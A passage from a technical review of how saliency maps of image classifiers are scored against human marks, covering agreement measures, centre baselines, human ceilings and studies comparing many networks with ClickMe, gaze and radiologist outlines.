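In the grid, this share is 2.2/4.2, or 0.52. A uniform map, with the same value everywhere, would have a share of 0.25 because the expert marked a quarter of the picture. The viceroy map is about twice as concentrated on the line as a uniform one. But the share doesn't necessarily fall when a map misses part of the marked area. If all 2.2 units were in a single cell of the third row, the share would be the same.

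The share also depends on where zero is. Adding 0.1 to every cell lowers the share from 0.52 to 0.45, although the differences between cells stay the same. This matters for RISE maps, which have no natural zero. Negative values are also a problem because they can bring the total close to zero.

A related measure uses only the order of the values. It takes the highest-valued cells, as many as the expert marked, and reports the fraction that lie inside the marks. The number of marked cells sets the cutoff, so no separate threshold is needed. Two of the grid's top four cells are in the third row, so the result is 0.5. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses this measure to compare maps with expert-drawn regions.

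Pearson correlation measures whether the saliency s and the human value h rise and fall together:

r = Σ(s_i − s̄)(h_i − h̄) / √[Σ(s_i − s̄)² × Σ(h_i − h̄)²],

where s̄ and h̄ are the averages. With h equal to 1 in the expert's row and 0 elsewhere, r is 0.56. Multiplying the whole map by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes nothing, so Pearson correlation can't distinguish a faint map from a strong one. Spearman correlation, the rank correlation of earlier sections, applies the same formula to the ranks of the cells, with tied cells sharing their average rank. Here it is 0.62. It ignores how large the differences between cells are. When the human map is also graded, the order of two faint background pixels counts for as much as the order of two bright ones.

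Squaring every value in the grid makes the peaks stand out more. Spearman correlation stays at 0.62, Pearson correlation falls slightly to 0.54, and the share inside the marks rises to 0.63. Whether the sharper map agrees better with the expert depends on which measure a researcher reports.

Jensen–Shannon and chi-square similarity treat both maps as probability distributions. A program divides each map by its total, which gives P for the saliency map and Q for the human marks, and takes the midpoint M = (P + Q)/2. In the form that Stefani and colleagues give,

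JSS = 1 − ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) − ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

CSS = 1 − Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q).

Identical maps score 1 on both Jensen–Shannon similarity and chi-square similarity. Maps with no overlap score 0 on the first and −1 on the second, so the two scales aren't directly comparable. The grid scores 0.67 on Jensen–Shannon similarity and 0.28 on chi-square similarity. Both measures ignore the total amount of saliency and the distance between the saliency and the marks. Saliency that misses the marks lowers the score by the same amount whether it falls on the next cell or in a far corner.

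The marks affect the result at least as much as the formula does. Suppose the human reference is an outline of the insect, which fills rows two and three. At a threshold of 0.5, IoU rises from 2/6 to 4/8. The share inside the marks rises from 0.52 to 0.90, and Pearson correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.71. All three scores rise although the map is no better at showing the black line. A uniform map would now have a share of 0.50, so relative to a uniform map, the viceroy map is now slightly less concentrated inside the marks.

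### The centre baseline

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that always highlights the middle can agree with people even though it depends on neither the classifier nor the photograph. Such a map's level of agreement is called the centre baseline. In the grid, a map of the four central cells has an IoU of 2/6 with the expert's row. At a threshold of 0.5, the viceroy map keeps exactly these cells, so its IoU is not evidence that it responded to the line.

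| Measure | Viceroy map | Centre map | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Tie between four cells, two of them marked | Tie between all cells |
| IoU at 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Dice at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Share inside the marks | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.62 | 0.33 | Undefined |
| Pearson correlation | 0.56 | 0.33 | Undefined |
| Jensen–Shannon similarity | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
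| Chi-square similarity | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

The correlations separate the viceroy map from the centre map because they also count the faint saliency at the two ends of the line.

On real photographs, the centre baseline can be very high. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, always pointing at the centre scored a hit rate of 69.5% on a collection where many pictures show a single large object. With one of the networks, relevance propagation scored lower than this, at 68.1%. On a more crowded collection, the centre scored 27.7%, so a hit rate of 60% would be excellent there but poor on the first collection.

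Researchers construct the centre map in different ways. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) uses a soft round blob:

C_ij = exp(−[(i − c)² + (j − c)²] / (2σ²)),

where c is the middle row and column, and σ is a quarter of the picture's width. If every threshold were available, the width of the blob wouldn't affect an IoU at the best threshold, since some threshold would cut out a central region of any size. It does matter when the thresholds come from a fixed list, and it also changes the Pearson correlation.

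Fel and colleagues compared the average ClickMe map, which is centre-biased, with the human map of each photograph. Only 42 of their 84 networks agreed with the human maps better than this average map did.

### The human ceiling

People don't mark exactly the same cells either, so researchers often divide a map's score by the human ceiling:

relative agreement = agreement of the map with people / agreement of people with one another.

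Suppose that a second expert marks only the first three cells of the third row. The experts' IoU is 3/4, and the viceroy map reaches 0.33/0.75, or 44% of the ceiling. The centre map also reaches 44%, so dividing by the ceiling doesn't remove the effect of the centre. Placing the score between the two references does:

(score − centre baseline) / (human ceiling − centre baseline).

For IoU, the viceroy map now gets 0. For Pearson correlation, where the experts agree at 0.83, it gets 0.45.

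Expressing a score as a percentage of the ceiling can also make a weak correlation look strong. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the gaze of 49 people describing photographs with the attention maps of captioning models. In one task, the average Spearman correlation between two people was only 0.248, so a model with a correlation of 0.222 reached 89% of the ceiling.

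Fel and colleagues divide a map's score by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the ClickMe players. Christian and colleagues base their ceiling on comparisons between individuals, who agree less than group averages do, so "89% of the ceiling" doesn't mean the same in both studies. A ceiling computed from pairs of people also isn't a strict limit, because a map close to the average of many people can match each of them better than they match one another.

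The same can happen with very simple maps. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, scored several reference maps against the gaze of people who viewed 300 photographs without a task. The centre map had a Pearson correlation of 0.38 with the gaze map, while a map of one person's gaze had 0.53. But on another measure, which adds up the smaller of P and Q at every pixel, the centre map scored 0.45 and the one-person map scored 0.38. One person looks at few places in two seconds, and this measure heavily penalises a map for missing places where others looked.

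### When the measures disagree

Stefani and colleagues compared saliency maps of chest X-rays with the gaze of one radiologist. One of their networks was a Vision Mamba, which processes the patches of an image as a sequence. Its maps had the highest Jensen–Shannon similarity (0.82) and chi-square similarity (0.87) in the study, but a Pearson correlation of −0.01. They conclude that the maps mark the right region and are uninformative only about how much each part of it matters.

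The three numbers don't establish this. Two maps with a chi-square similarity of exactly 1 are identical, and identical maps have a correlation of 1 unless they are completely flat. A similarity close to 1 with no correlation therefore suggests that both maps are nearly flat, or that a few extreme pixels dominate the correlation. A nearly flat map has about as much saliency where the radiologist looked as it has everywhere else.

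An almost uniform map can have a high chi-square similarity without locating anything, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the gaze is three times as dense in the upper half of a picture as in the lower half, and that the saliency map has only faint vertical stripes, alternating between 5% above and 5% below its average. The stripes are unrelated to the two halves, so the correlation is 0. The chi-square similarity is still 0.87, the same as for the X-rays.

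By the formula above, this striped map has a Jensen–Shannon similarity (JSS) of 0.95, not the 0.82 that Stefani and colleagues report for the X-rays. But their printed formulas can't have produced both their JSS and their chi-square similarity. By those formulas, chi-square similarity is never higher than 2 × JSS − 1, which is 0.64 when JSS is 0.82. Their figures would fit if they used natural logarithms and subtracted the square root of the divergence from 1. Calculated this way, the striped map's JSS is also 0.82, so it matches the X-ray result on all three measures.

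This makes a diffuse map a serious alternative, though not a proven one. Stefani and colleagues stretch each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which would strengthen simple stripes unless a few unusually low pixels took up the bottom of the range. Two other results fit a diffuse map. Both similarities varied little from one X-ray to the next, with standard deviations of about 0.02, and the maps were uncorrelated with those of the other two networks they were compared with. Stefani and colleagues describe the Vision Mamba maps as highly localised, but a few bright specks on an even background would look localised in a heat map even if most of the total saliency were in the background.

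Measuring the spread of the maps would help to settle the matter. Christian and colleagues use the normalised entropy,

H = −Σ P log P / log n,

where n is the number of cells. H is 1 for a uniform map and 0 for a single bright cell, and n^H is the effective number of cells in use. For the viceroy grid, H is 0.77, or about 8.6 of the 16 cells, while the expert used 4. In their own study, the models that agreed best with human gaze spread their attention over about 195 of 196 patches. People concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Spearman correlation doesn't penalise this because it uses only the order of the values, however small the differences. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that diffuse maps may score well partly because they cover the places people look at while exploring a picture.

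The X-ray study could also score a uniform map, a centre map and the radiologist's gaze on a different X-ray. If these also scored about 0.82, the high similarity would not be evidence that the network had found the right place. Bylinskii and colleagues found a similar effect with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares Q with P directly instead of with their midpoint. A uniform map diverged from the gaze map by 2.09 and a single person's map by 6.19, where lower is better. The measure severely penalises values near zero where people looked, and a uniform map has none.

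### What to report

The way a map is prepared can matter as much as the model behind it. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) took models that predict gaze and produced a separate map from each model for every measure. For one model, Pearson correlation was 0.81 with the map made for that measure, but 0.37 with the map made for a measure that discounts the centre of the picture. Readers therefore need more than the name of a measure and a score. A report of agreement should state:

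- **The question.** What people had to mark, and which target class and rival the saliency map explains.
- **The preparation of both maps.** Their resolution, any blurring or rescaling, and the treatment of negative values.
- **The threshold**, and which images the researchers used to choose it.
- **The exact formulas**, including any logarithms and roots. One measure is rarely enough. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports five, each with its mean and standard deviation over the images.
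- **How the scores were combined.** Singh, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Saliency Maps and Human-Labeled Regions of Interest*, scored skin disease cases with one to six photographs each, and kept the highest score in each case. This gives cases with more photographs a better chance of a high score.
- **Reference maps.** The scores of a uniform map, a centre map and people's marks from another picture.
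- **The human ceiling.** How many people it comes from, whether it compares individuals or groups, and the map's score before division.

For the viceroy grid, the report might give the saliency map's IoU as 0.33 at a threshold of 0.5, fixed in advance, compared with 0.33 for the centre map and 0.75 for the second expert. It might also give the saliency map's Pearson correlation as 0.56, compared with 0.33 for the centre map and 0.83 for the second expert.

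## How closely classifiers have matched people

Researchers have compared the saliency maps of several hundred image classifiers with the parts of images that people mark. On photographs of everyday objects, the classifiers' gradient maps agree with people far less than people agree with one another, and agreement has tended to fall as accuracy rises beyond a certain point. Using a different saliency method can change the agreement scores and even the ranking of the classifiers.

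### Eighty-four networks and the ClickMe maps

Most later work starts from Fel and colleagues' 2022 comparison of 84 networks. Most were convolutional, but ten were vision transformers and some had been trained to withstand noise or deliberate tampering. For each network, they computed plain gradient maps on the ClickMe photographs from ImageNet's held-out test images, choosing the gradient because it works on every network without any settings to adjust. They report the average rank correlation between each network's maps and the players' maps as a percentage of the human ceiling, which is 0.66.

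DenseNet121 matched people best, reaching 38% of the ceiling, a correlation of about 0.25. ConvNext was the most accurate classifier, with 85.8% of its labels correct, but reached only 22% of the ceiling, a correlation of about 0.15. BagNet33, which adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, also reached 22%, although only 63% of its labels were correct. Half of the networks did no better than the centre baseline.

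Fel and colleagues conclude that agreement has worsened as accuracy has improved beyond that of DenseNet121. They draw this trade-off through the networks that agree best with people for their level of accuracy. Many others with similar accuracy agree much less, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a network agrees with people. The pattern was similar on the 200 Clicktionary photographs, and the networks' scores on the two collections had a correlation of 0.77.

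These results are dated, since none of the networks is newer than 2022. Fel and colleagues were unsure at the time how to interpret the decline. The most accurate networks may use better strategies than people do, or they may have gained accuracy by exploiting quirks of ImageNet, whose labels contain errors.

### Whether people and networks use the same parts in the same way

Two observers can point to the same part of a picture and still use it differently, so Fel and colleagues ran a timed experiment with 199 online participants. They used grey versions of the Clicktionary photographs, half of animals and half of vehicles. A noise pattern hid most of each picture. The visible part began at the pixel that Clicktionary players had found most important and grew outwards to cover between 1% and 100% of the important pixels.

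Each picture appeared for 0.4 seconds, and participants had to press a key for "animal" or "not an animal" within 0.55 seconds of its appearance according to the main text, or 0.65 according to the appendix. Nobody saw the same photograph twice. The networks classified the same pictures, and an answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 labels was an animal. Fel and colleagues then compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the picture became visible, relative to each observer's accuracy on complete pictures.

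Again, the more accurate networks tended to resemble people less. A vision transformer needed to see more of the important region than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. BagNet33, which had only tied with ConvNext on the ClickMe maps, matched people most closely.

A network's agreement with people on the location of the important parts was only weakly related to its agreement on how to use them. Across the networks, scores in the timed experiment correlated at 0.51 with ClickMe scores and 0.21 with Clicktionary scores. The second correlation was too low to distinguish from chance, even though the experiment revealed the same regions that Clicktionary players had chosen.

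The experiment doesn't need a saliency map from the network, so a faulty saliency method can't explain its result. But pictures surrounded by noise were unfamiliar to the networks, and the vision transformer may have done poorly because of the noise rather than because few features were visible. The categories were also as broad as in the earlier ClickMe experiment, so a network could match people perfectly without being able to tell a viceroy butterfly from a monarch.

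### Newer networks and different training

The same research group later studied a much larger set of networks in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, which covers hundreds from a public library that spans a decade of designs. On a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, 111 of them were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. Agreement with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy, peaked at a convolutional network trained on images altered to mislead it, and then dropped steeply. A network's training data and training method helped to predict its agreement among networks less accurate than the one at the peak, but not among more accurate ones.

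According to the review, the best network captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. Taken literally, this would require a correlation of about 0.71, which is higher than the 0.66 correlation between maps from two halves of the players. The figure is therefore probably relative to the human ceiling. If it means half of that ceiling, as the percentages in the 2022 study suggest, the correlation is about 0.33, and the network accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance.

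EVA-02, one of the most accurate networks in this comparison, dates from 2023. Most of the strongest models of 2026 are private, and outsiders can't compute gradient maps without a network's weights, so the decline may or may not have continued.

Comparing existing networks also can't show what caused the decline, because newer networks differ from older ones in design, size and training data all at once. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) holds these three things constant across eleven networks and varies only what the networks are trained to do. One network learned only to choose the right label, another learned only which images are likely to occur, without using labels, and the rest learned both in different proportions.

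Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest at one of the mixtures of label-based and label-free training. That it was higher than with labels alone shows that agreement depends on what a network was trained to do, and not only on its design or the pictures it saw. It is unsurprising that label-free training alone did not give the highest agreement, because nothing in it encourages a network to score parts of a picture as people do when they explain a label. Fel and colleagues raised both accuracy and agreement by training networks on the human marks, which shows that a network can have high accuracy and high agreement together.

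### Scores against object boxes

Bang and colleagues compared saliency maps from 195 ImageNet networks with ImageNet's object bounding boxes. They computed gradient maps for all 195 networks, and also Grad-CAM maps for the 150 with convolutional layers. The networks had between 1 million and 200 million weights, and their accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points.

Each network's average IoU with the boxes was between 0 and 0.2 for gradient maps and between 0.1 and 0.6 for Grad-CAM. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds. For gradient maps, Bang and colleagues kept the pixels with values more than one standard deviation above the average. If the values followed a normal distribution, this would be 16% of the image. Even if all of those pixels lay inside a box that filled half the image, the IoU would be only 0.16/0.5 = 0.32. For Grad-CAM, they used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which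 can keep a much larger region.

Transformers had lower scores than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in behaviour. A transformer processes the picture in patches, and its gradient map often consists of small rectangles, which changes how the map overlaps with a box. The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered much less, since the two measures ranked the networks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

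Some highly accurate networks had low agreement with the boxes, which can happen when a network relies on the surroundings. Some inaccurate networks had high agreement, since a network can use a bad cue on the right object. Bang and colleagues suggest the example of a network that recognises apples only by their red colour.

Bang and colleagues had also expected networks with higher agreement to generalise better to new images. They took each network's internal representation of the small photographs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and fitted a simple classifier to one example per category. The accuracy of these classifiers was unrelated to the networks' agreement scores on ImageNet. Bang and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 pictures usually contain just one object, so the test may have been too easy for ignoring the background to help. Until someone finds a link on harder images,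 high agreement with boxes is no reason to expect a network to generalise well.

The box results are consistent with the decline on ClickMe, because the two comparisons measure different things. If a network shifted its attention from a dog's face to its coat, it would match the ClickMe players less closely, since they favour faces, but its attention would stay inside the box.

### When the saliency method changes the ranking

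A smaller study shows how much the measured agreement can depend on the saliency method. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer compared saliency maps from two convolutional networks and two transformers with the masks that Mohseni and colleagues had collected for 100 ImageNet photographs. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores whole regions of the picture instead of single pixels. The table gives the average IoU.

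| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |

Of the four networks, Swin matched the human marks most closely with Grad-CAM and least closely with XRAI, even though the networks, photographs and marks were the same. Using only one of the methods might therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about Swin from using only the other.

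With Grad-CAM, Swin scored significantly higher than EfficientNet, but its difference from ResNet-101 was not statistically significant. With XRAI, both convolutional networks scored significantly higher than both transformers. Morrison and colleagues call the work preliminary. They took the transformers' Grad-CAM maps from the last layer, which can be defined in more than one way. Still, the results for these four networks show that a ranking can reverse when the saliency method changes. A claim that one type of network is more human-like needs to hold for several saliency methods, preferably ones that have passed a faithfulness test on each network.

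### Gaze on birds, X-rays and faces

Stefani and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking in place of drawn or clicked marks. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet50), a vision transformer and a Vision Mamba on three tasks, without showing them any gaze data. People had viewed the pictures under quite different instructions:

- **Birds.** Twenty-five people with no special knowledge of birds studied photographs of two similar species to find the differences. They then had three seconds to decide which of the two a new photograph showed.
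- **Chest X-rays.** One radiologist read 1,083 X-rays, and the networks sorted them into normal, pneumonia and heart failure.
- **Faces.** Twenty people looked freely at 120 faces for three seconds each. The networks had to name the emotion, but the viewers had no task.

The table gives the average Pearson correlation with gaze on the test pictures. In the frozen transformer, only the output layer and the starting value of the summary were trained for the new task, and all other weights kept their values from ImageNet training.

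| Network | Saliency method | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| ResNet50 | Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| ResNet50 | Ablation-CAM | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer | Relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Vision transformer, frozen | Relevance propagation | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba | Relevance propagation | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

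The correlations for birds and faces aren't comparable with those in the ClickMe study, though they are much higher. Birds and faces usually fill the middle of the picture, and the tables include neither a centre baseline nor a human ceiling. Some of the 0.74 correlation for birds may reflect the bird's position.

The table also can't separate the effect of the network from that of the saliency method, because each type of network had its own method. The ResNet50 maps had 14 by 14 cells and the transformer maps 28 by 28. A coarse map becomes a smooth blob when enlarged, and gaze maps are smooth blobs too. This similarity could raise the correlation for ResNet50 even if both networks relied on the same parts of the bird.

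Accuracy was a poor guide to agreement here as well. On the birds, ResNet50 and Vision Mamba were almost equally accurate, at 84.5% and 84.3%, but their correlations with gaze were 0.74 and 0.13. The transformer was the most accurate, at 87.6%, but its correlation fell between theirs.

The bird task is closest to the question about the viceroy, since the viewers had to tell two similar species apart. The networks, however, chose among 200 species, and their maps highlighted what supported the chosen species, not how it differed from a particular alternative. Stefani and colleagues note that novices' gaze probably depends on the pair they have just studied, because they look at finer details when the species are very similar.

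On the faces, people looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while the ResNet50 maps were strongest around the mouth and cheeks. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies too much on the mouth. But the viewers weren't trying to recognise an emotion, and the shape of the mouth is good evidence for a smile.

A single measure would be most misleading on the X-rays. Freezing the transformer raised its Jensen–Shannon similarity to the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65, but its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8% and its Pearson correlation from 0.16 to −0.04. The drop in accuracy means eight more mistakes on a test set of 107 X-rays. Stefani and colleagues suggest that freezing could make explanations of medical images more stable and meaningful. The correlation gives little support to this, and a more evenly spread map would also produce higher similarity with no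 correlation, as with their Vision Mamba. On birds and faces, freezing lowered the similarity, the correlation and the accuracy.

The networks' maps also differed from one another on the X-rays. The Grad-CAM maps of ResNet50 and the maps of the ordinary transformer had a correlation of 0.74 on birds and 0.70 on faces, but only 0.22 on X-rays. At least one network's maps must therefore differ considerably from any single standard for reading an X-ray, whether that standard is the radiologist's gaze or something else.

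### Seven methods against radiologists

Outlines by several radiologists, unlike one radiologist's gaze, can be used to measure how far specialists agree. On a test set of 668 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion, and three others independently outlined the same findings. Researchers used the first group's outlines as the reference and scored both the second group and seven saliency methods against them. The methods included Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion.

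All seven saliency methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower.

The results for "support devices", such as tubes, wires and pacemakers, are relevant to the viceroy's black line. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the network would score the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. But its maps had an average IoU of only 0.16 with the outlines, and the highest point lay on a device in 36% of cases. Across all the findings, Grad-CAM did worse on small or elongated shapes. Its cells are so coarse that the peak can easily fall beside a tube that the network has used.

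For consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice that of the second group of radiologists. The gap is probably due more to differences in how radiologists draw outlines than to the accuracy of the map. Consolidation has edges that are hard to define, so two specialists can recognise the same finding and draw quite different outlines, and a broad blob may overlap with the reference better than a small or misplaced outline. The hit rate ignores the edges, and on that measure Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the radiologists for any finding.

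The networks in this comparison have older designs, but Grad-CAM is still commonly used. The scores alone can't show whether the mismatch with what people pointed to came from the networks or the maps.

### Gaze while describing a picture

Christian and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to vision-language models, which take in a picture and produce text. The 49 participants and the models either described a photograph or said what a person in it was paying attention to, rather than classifying it. The maps showed how much weight the text-producing part of the model gave to each patch, averaged over all the words, so they don't explain the score of any label.

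In one study, researchers built four models by combining two image networks with two text generators. Models with an LSTM, an older type of text generator, reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling, while those with a transformer reached 47% to 74%. The type of text generator accounted for 43% of the variance in agreement, and the type of image network for only 9%. Convolutional networks did somewhat better than vision transformers with both text generators.

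These percentages aren't comparable with the 38% for DenseNet121, because the ceiling here comes from pairs of individuals. When the task was to describe the picture, a map of visually distinctive places, made without any trained network, agreed with gaze about as well as the best model did. The LSTM models' maps also changed less from one task to the other than people's gaze did. A map that stays much the same whatever the task can mark the places people find interesting, but it reveals little about why the model gave a particular answer. Two far larger models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, had agreement comparable to the best small model's, so size brought no clear advantage.

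### Why agreement might be low

*Sparks of Explainability*, Thomas Fel's doctoral thesis, considers two reasons why saliency maps often fail to help people understand a network. The network may not reason as people do, or the maps may leave out too much, since they show which parts of an image matter to the network but not what it detects there. Either could also explain low agreement with human marks, but so could the map and the marks answering different questions.

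The saliency method accounts for part of the low scores. In the 2022 study, the gradient map of an ordinary vision transformer reached 28.7% of the ceiling, a correlation of about 0.19. Fel and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.39 between the ClickMe maps and attention rollout for the same kind of transformer. It isn't clear whether they divided this figure by the ceiling, but it is higher than the gradient's score either way. Rollout's better agreement doesn't make it a better explanation, because it ignores the label, but it does show that 28.7% doesn't measure how much of the human strategy the transformer has learned.

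Poor maps are a less convincing explanation for the decline among accurate networks. If specks in the gradient maps caused the decline, averaging neighbouring pixels should remove it. Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with maps 4 and 16 times coarser, and the decline remained. The gradients of newer designs may still differ from those of older ones in ways that averaging doesn't fix.

Evidence that doesn't involve saliency maps also suggests a real difference in strategy. It includes the timed experiment and recordings of brain cells in monkeys looking at pictures. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* reports that networks became better at predicting these cells' responses until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and worse after that. The researchers believe that the most accurate networks exploit background textures, overall image statistics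 and even written labels in the picture. The experiments with people and monkeys support the idea that the strategy changed, but they don't identify the features involved. To identify them, researchers would have to remove the suspected features and measure the effect on the class scores, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag on the horse pictures.

Another part of the decline may come from what the players mark. More than a hundred of ImageNet's labels are dog breeds, and a network can't become very accurate without telling similar breeds apart. ClickMe players often mark the face, which is enough to recognise a dog but may not distinguish one breed from another. If a more accurate network uses the coat or the shape of the ears, it will agree less with the players, even though dog breeders might look at the same features. Researchers could test this by measuring the decline separately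 for labels that are easily confused with others, such as dog breeds, and for labels that aren't. If agreement fell mainly for the dogs, they could then collect marks from breeders.

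## Interpreting a match or a mismatch, and training for a match

A low agreement score can have four causes. The saliency map may not reflect what the classifier uses, the map and the human marks may show different things, the classifier may use other valid evidence for the label, or it may rely on a spurious feature. Only the last is a fault in the classifier.

Suppose the map for the viceroy is brightest on a willow leaf behind the butterfly, while the expert marked only the black line. The table gives a test for each possible cause, in the order to try them.

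| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The map is not faithful | Cover the leaf and record the viceroy score minus the monarch score | The lead hardly changes |
| The map and the marks answer different questions | Make a contrastive map with "monarch" as the rival | The new map marks the black line |
| The classifier has another good reason | Show an expert the highlighted feature, and test the classifier on photographs from other places | The expert accepts the feature, and accuracy holds up |
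| The classifier relies on a spurious feature | Paste the leaf into photographs of monarchs | Many labels change to "viceroy" |

If the map fails the first test, its disagreement with the expert is not evidence about the classifier. Covering the black line is also useful. If the lead falls even though the map left the line dark, the map is incomplete, and the classifier has more in common with the expert than the score suggests.

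Editing the image shows that a classifier depends on a feature, but not whether the feature is a good reason. Pasting a viceroy's wing border onto a monarch might also change the label, and an expert would find nothing wrong with that. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, note that calling a feature spurious ultimately takes knowledge of the subject. They measure the dependence itself with a spurious score:

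spurious score = images that change to the suspect label when the feature is added / images that had another label before.

If pasting in the willow leaf changes the network's label from "monarch" to "viceroy" in 180 of 200 photographs, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treat a network as dependent on the feature if it scores above 0.85 and as independent of it if it scores below 0.1. Pasting in a different leaf would show whether the network responds to willow leaves in particular or to any large green object.

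### Two classifiers with a known fault

Bang and colleagues planted a spurious feature to test whether agreement scores can expose it. They added a small coloured square to the top left corner of pictures of handwritten digits. In one version of the collection, the square's colour identified the digit (red for 0, orange for 1, and so on), while in the other it was random. They trained one network on each version and computed gradient maps for test pictures. They used pictures with matching colours to measure how often the map's highest point lay on the digit, and pictures with random colours to measure how often it lay on the square.

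| | Trained with random colours | Trained with matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours match the digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when colours are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Highest point of the map on the digit (matching colours) | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Highest point of the map on the square (random colours) | 0% | 93.7% |

On the matching test pictures, the misled network looks slightly better than the sound one. The agreement score identifies it as misled, and randomising the colours confirms that it relied on the square.

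The highest point of the sound network's saliency map missed the digit in 30% of the pictures, even though the digit was the only part of the picture that was useful in training. This is probably because gradients can also be large at empty pixels where an extra stroke would turn one digit into another. A score of 70% is therefore about the best this method can give here. Without the sound network for comparison, that score might have been mistaken for a sign that a network was partly faulty.

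Bang and colleagues then used photographs of faces. They trained one network on pictures in which hair colour predicted whether a person was smiling, with a bias of 100 to 1, and a second on a balanced selection. On test pictures with a milder form of the same bias, the biased network was right 93.6% of the time and the balanced one 91.8%. On a balanced test set, the biased network's accuracy fell to 66.2%. It was almost always right for the two common combinations of hair colour and expression, but right only 15% and 47% of the time for the two rare ones.

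The highest point of the biased network's Grad-CAM map was never on the mouth. For the balanced network it was on the mouth in 26.3% of the pictures, which is also low. Bang and colleagues point out that the balanced network's maps included cheeks and eyes, which also change when a person smiles.

### Three classifiers with different reasons

In another experiment, Bang and colleagues trained three networks on the balanced faces and compared their maps with several parts of the face. The last three columns give the share of pictures in which the map's highest point fell on each part.

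| Network | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% |

The highest point of network B's saliency map was on the hair in only 0.15% of the pictures, and nothing in its training favoured hair. But if people had marked only the mouth, network B would have looked as bad as the network that had learned hair colour, and the two could not have been told apart. The third cause in the procedure is much easier to recognise when people mark several acceptable features.

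The maps suggest that A uses the mouth, B the nose and C both. Grad-CAM is coarse and the nose is close to the mouth, so it would be useful to check this by covering each feature in turn. If the maps are right, covering the mouth should lower A's accuracy the most. The difference matters in practice because B might still recognise a smile behind a face mask.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, show that a network's reason for a classification can look arbitrary to a person. They made pictures of 5 by 5 pixels in two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every picture, yet the network learned the corner rule each time they trained it. A person who had noticed the top-row rule instead would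 have disagreed with every one of these networks about which pixels mattered, even though the networks' rule was also correct.

### When nobody suspects the feature

Bang and colleagues say that their scores can find a spurious feature without prior knowledge of it. Adebayo and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about saliency maps. They pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children in one age group, and in other experiments added a striped pattern or blurred the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They confirmed with the spurious score that the networks relied on the added feature, then used the similarity measure SSIM to compare those networks' maps with the maps of normal networks.

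The gradient results for the hand X-rays with the tag were as follows:

- **Misled network, X-rays with the tag.** The maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Someone who already suspects the tag can therefore see it.
- **Misled and normal networks, X-rays without the tag.** The two sets of maps had a similarity of 0.37. They differ, but nothing in them points to a tag that isn't there.
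- **Normal network, X-rays with the tag.** The maps had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map for the tag, although this network didn't rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a false alarm.

The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. In a related experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. SmoothGrad maps made people more cautious about a misled classifier, but not enough to reject it. The median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with the maps, whether or not participants had heard about possible spurious features.

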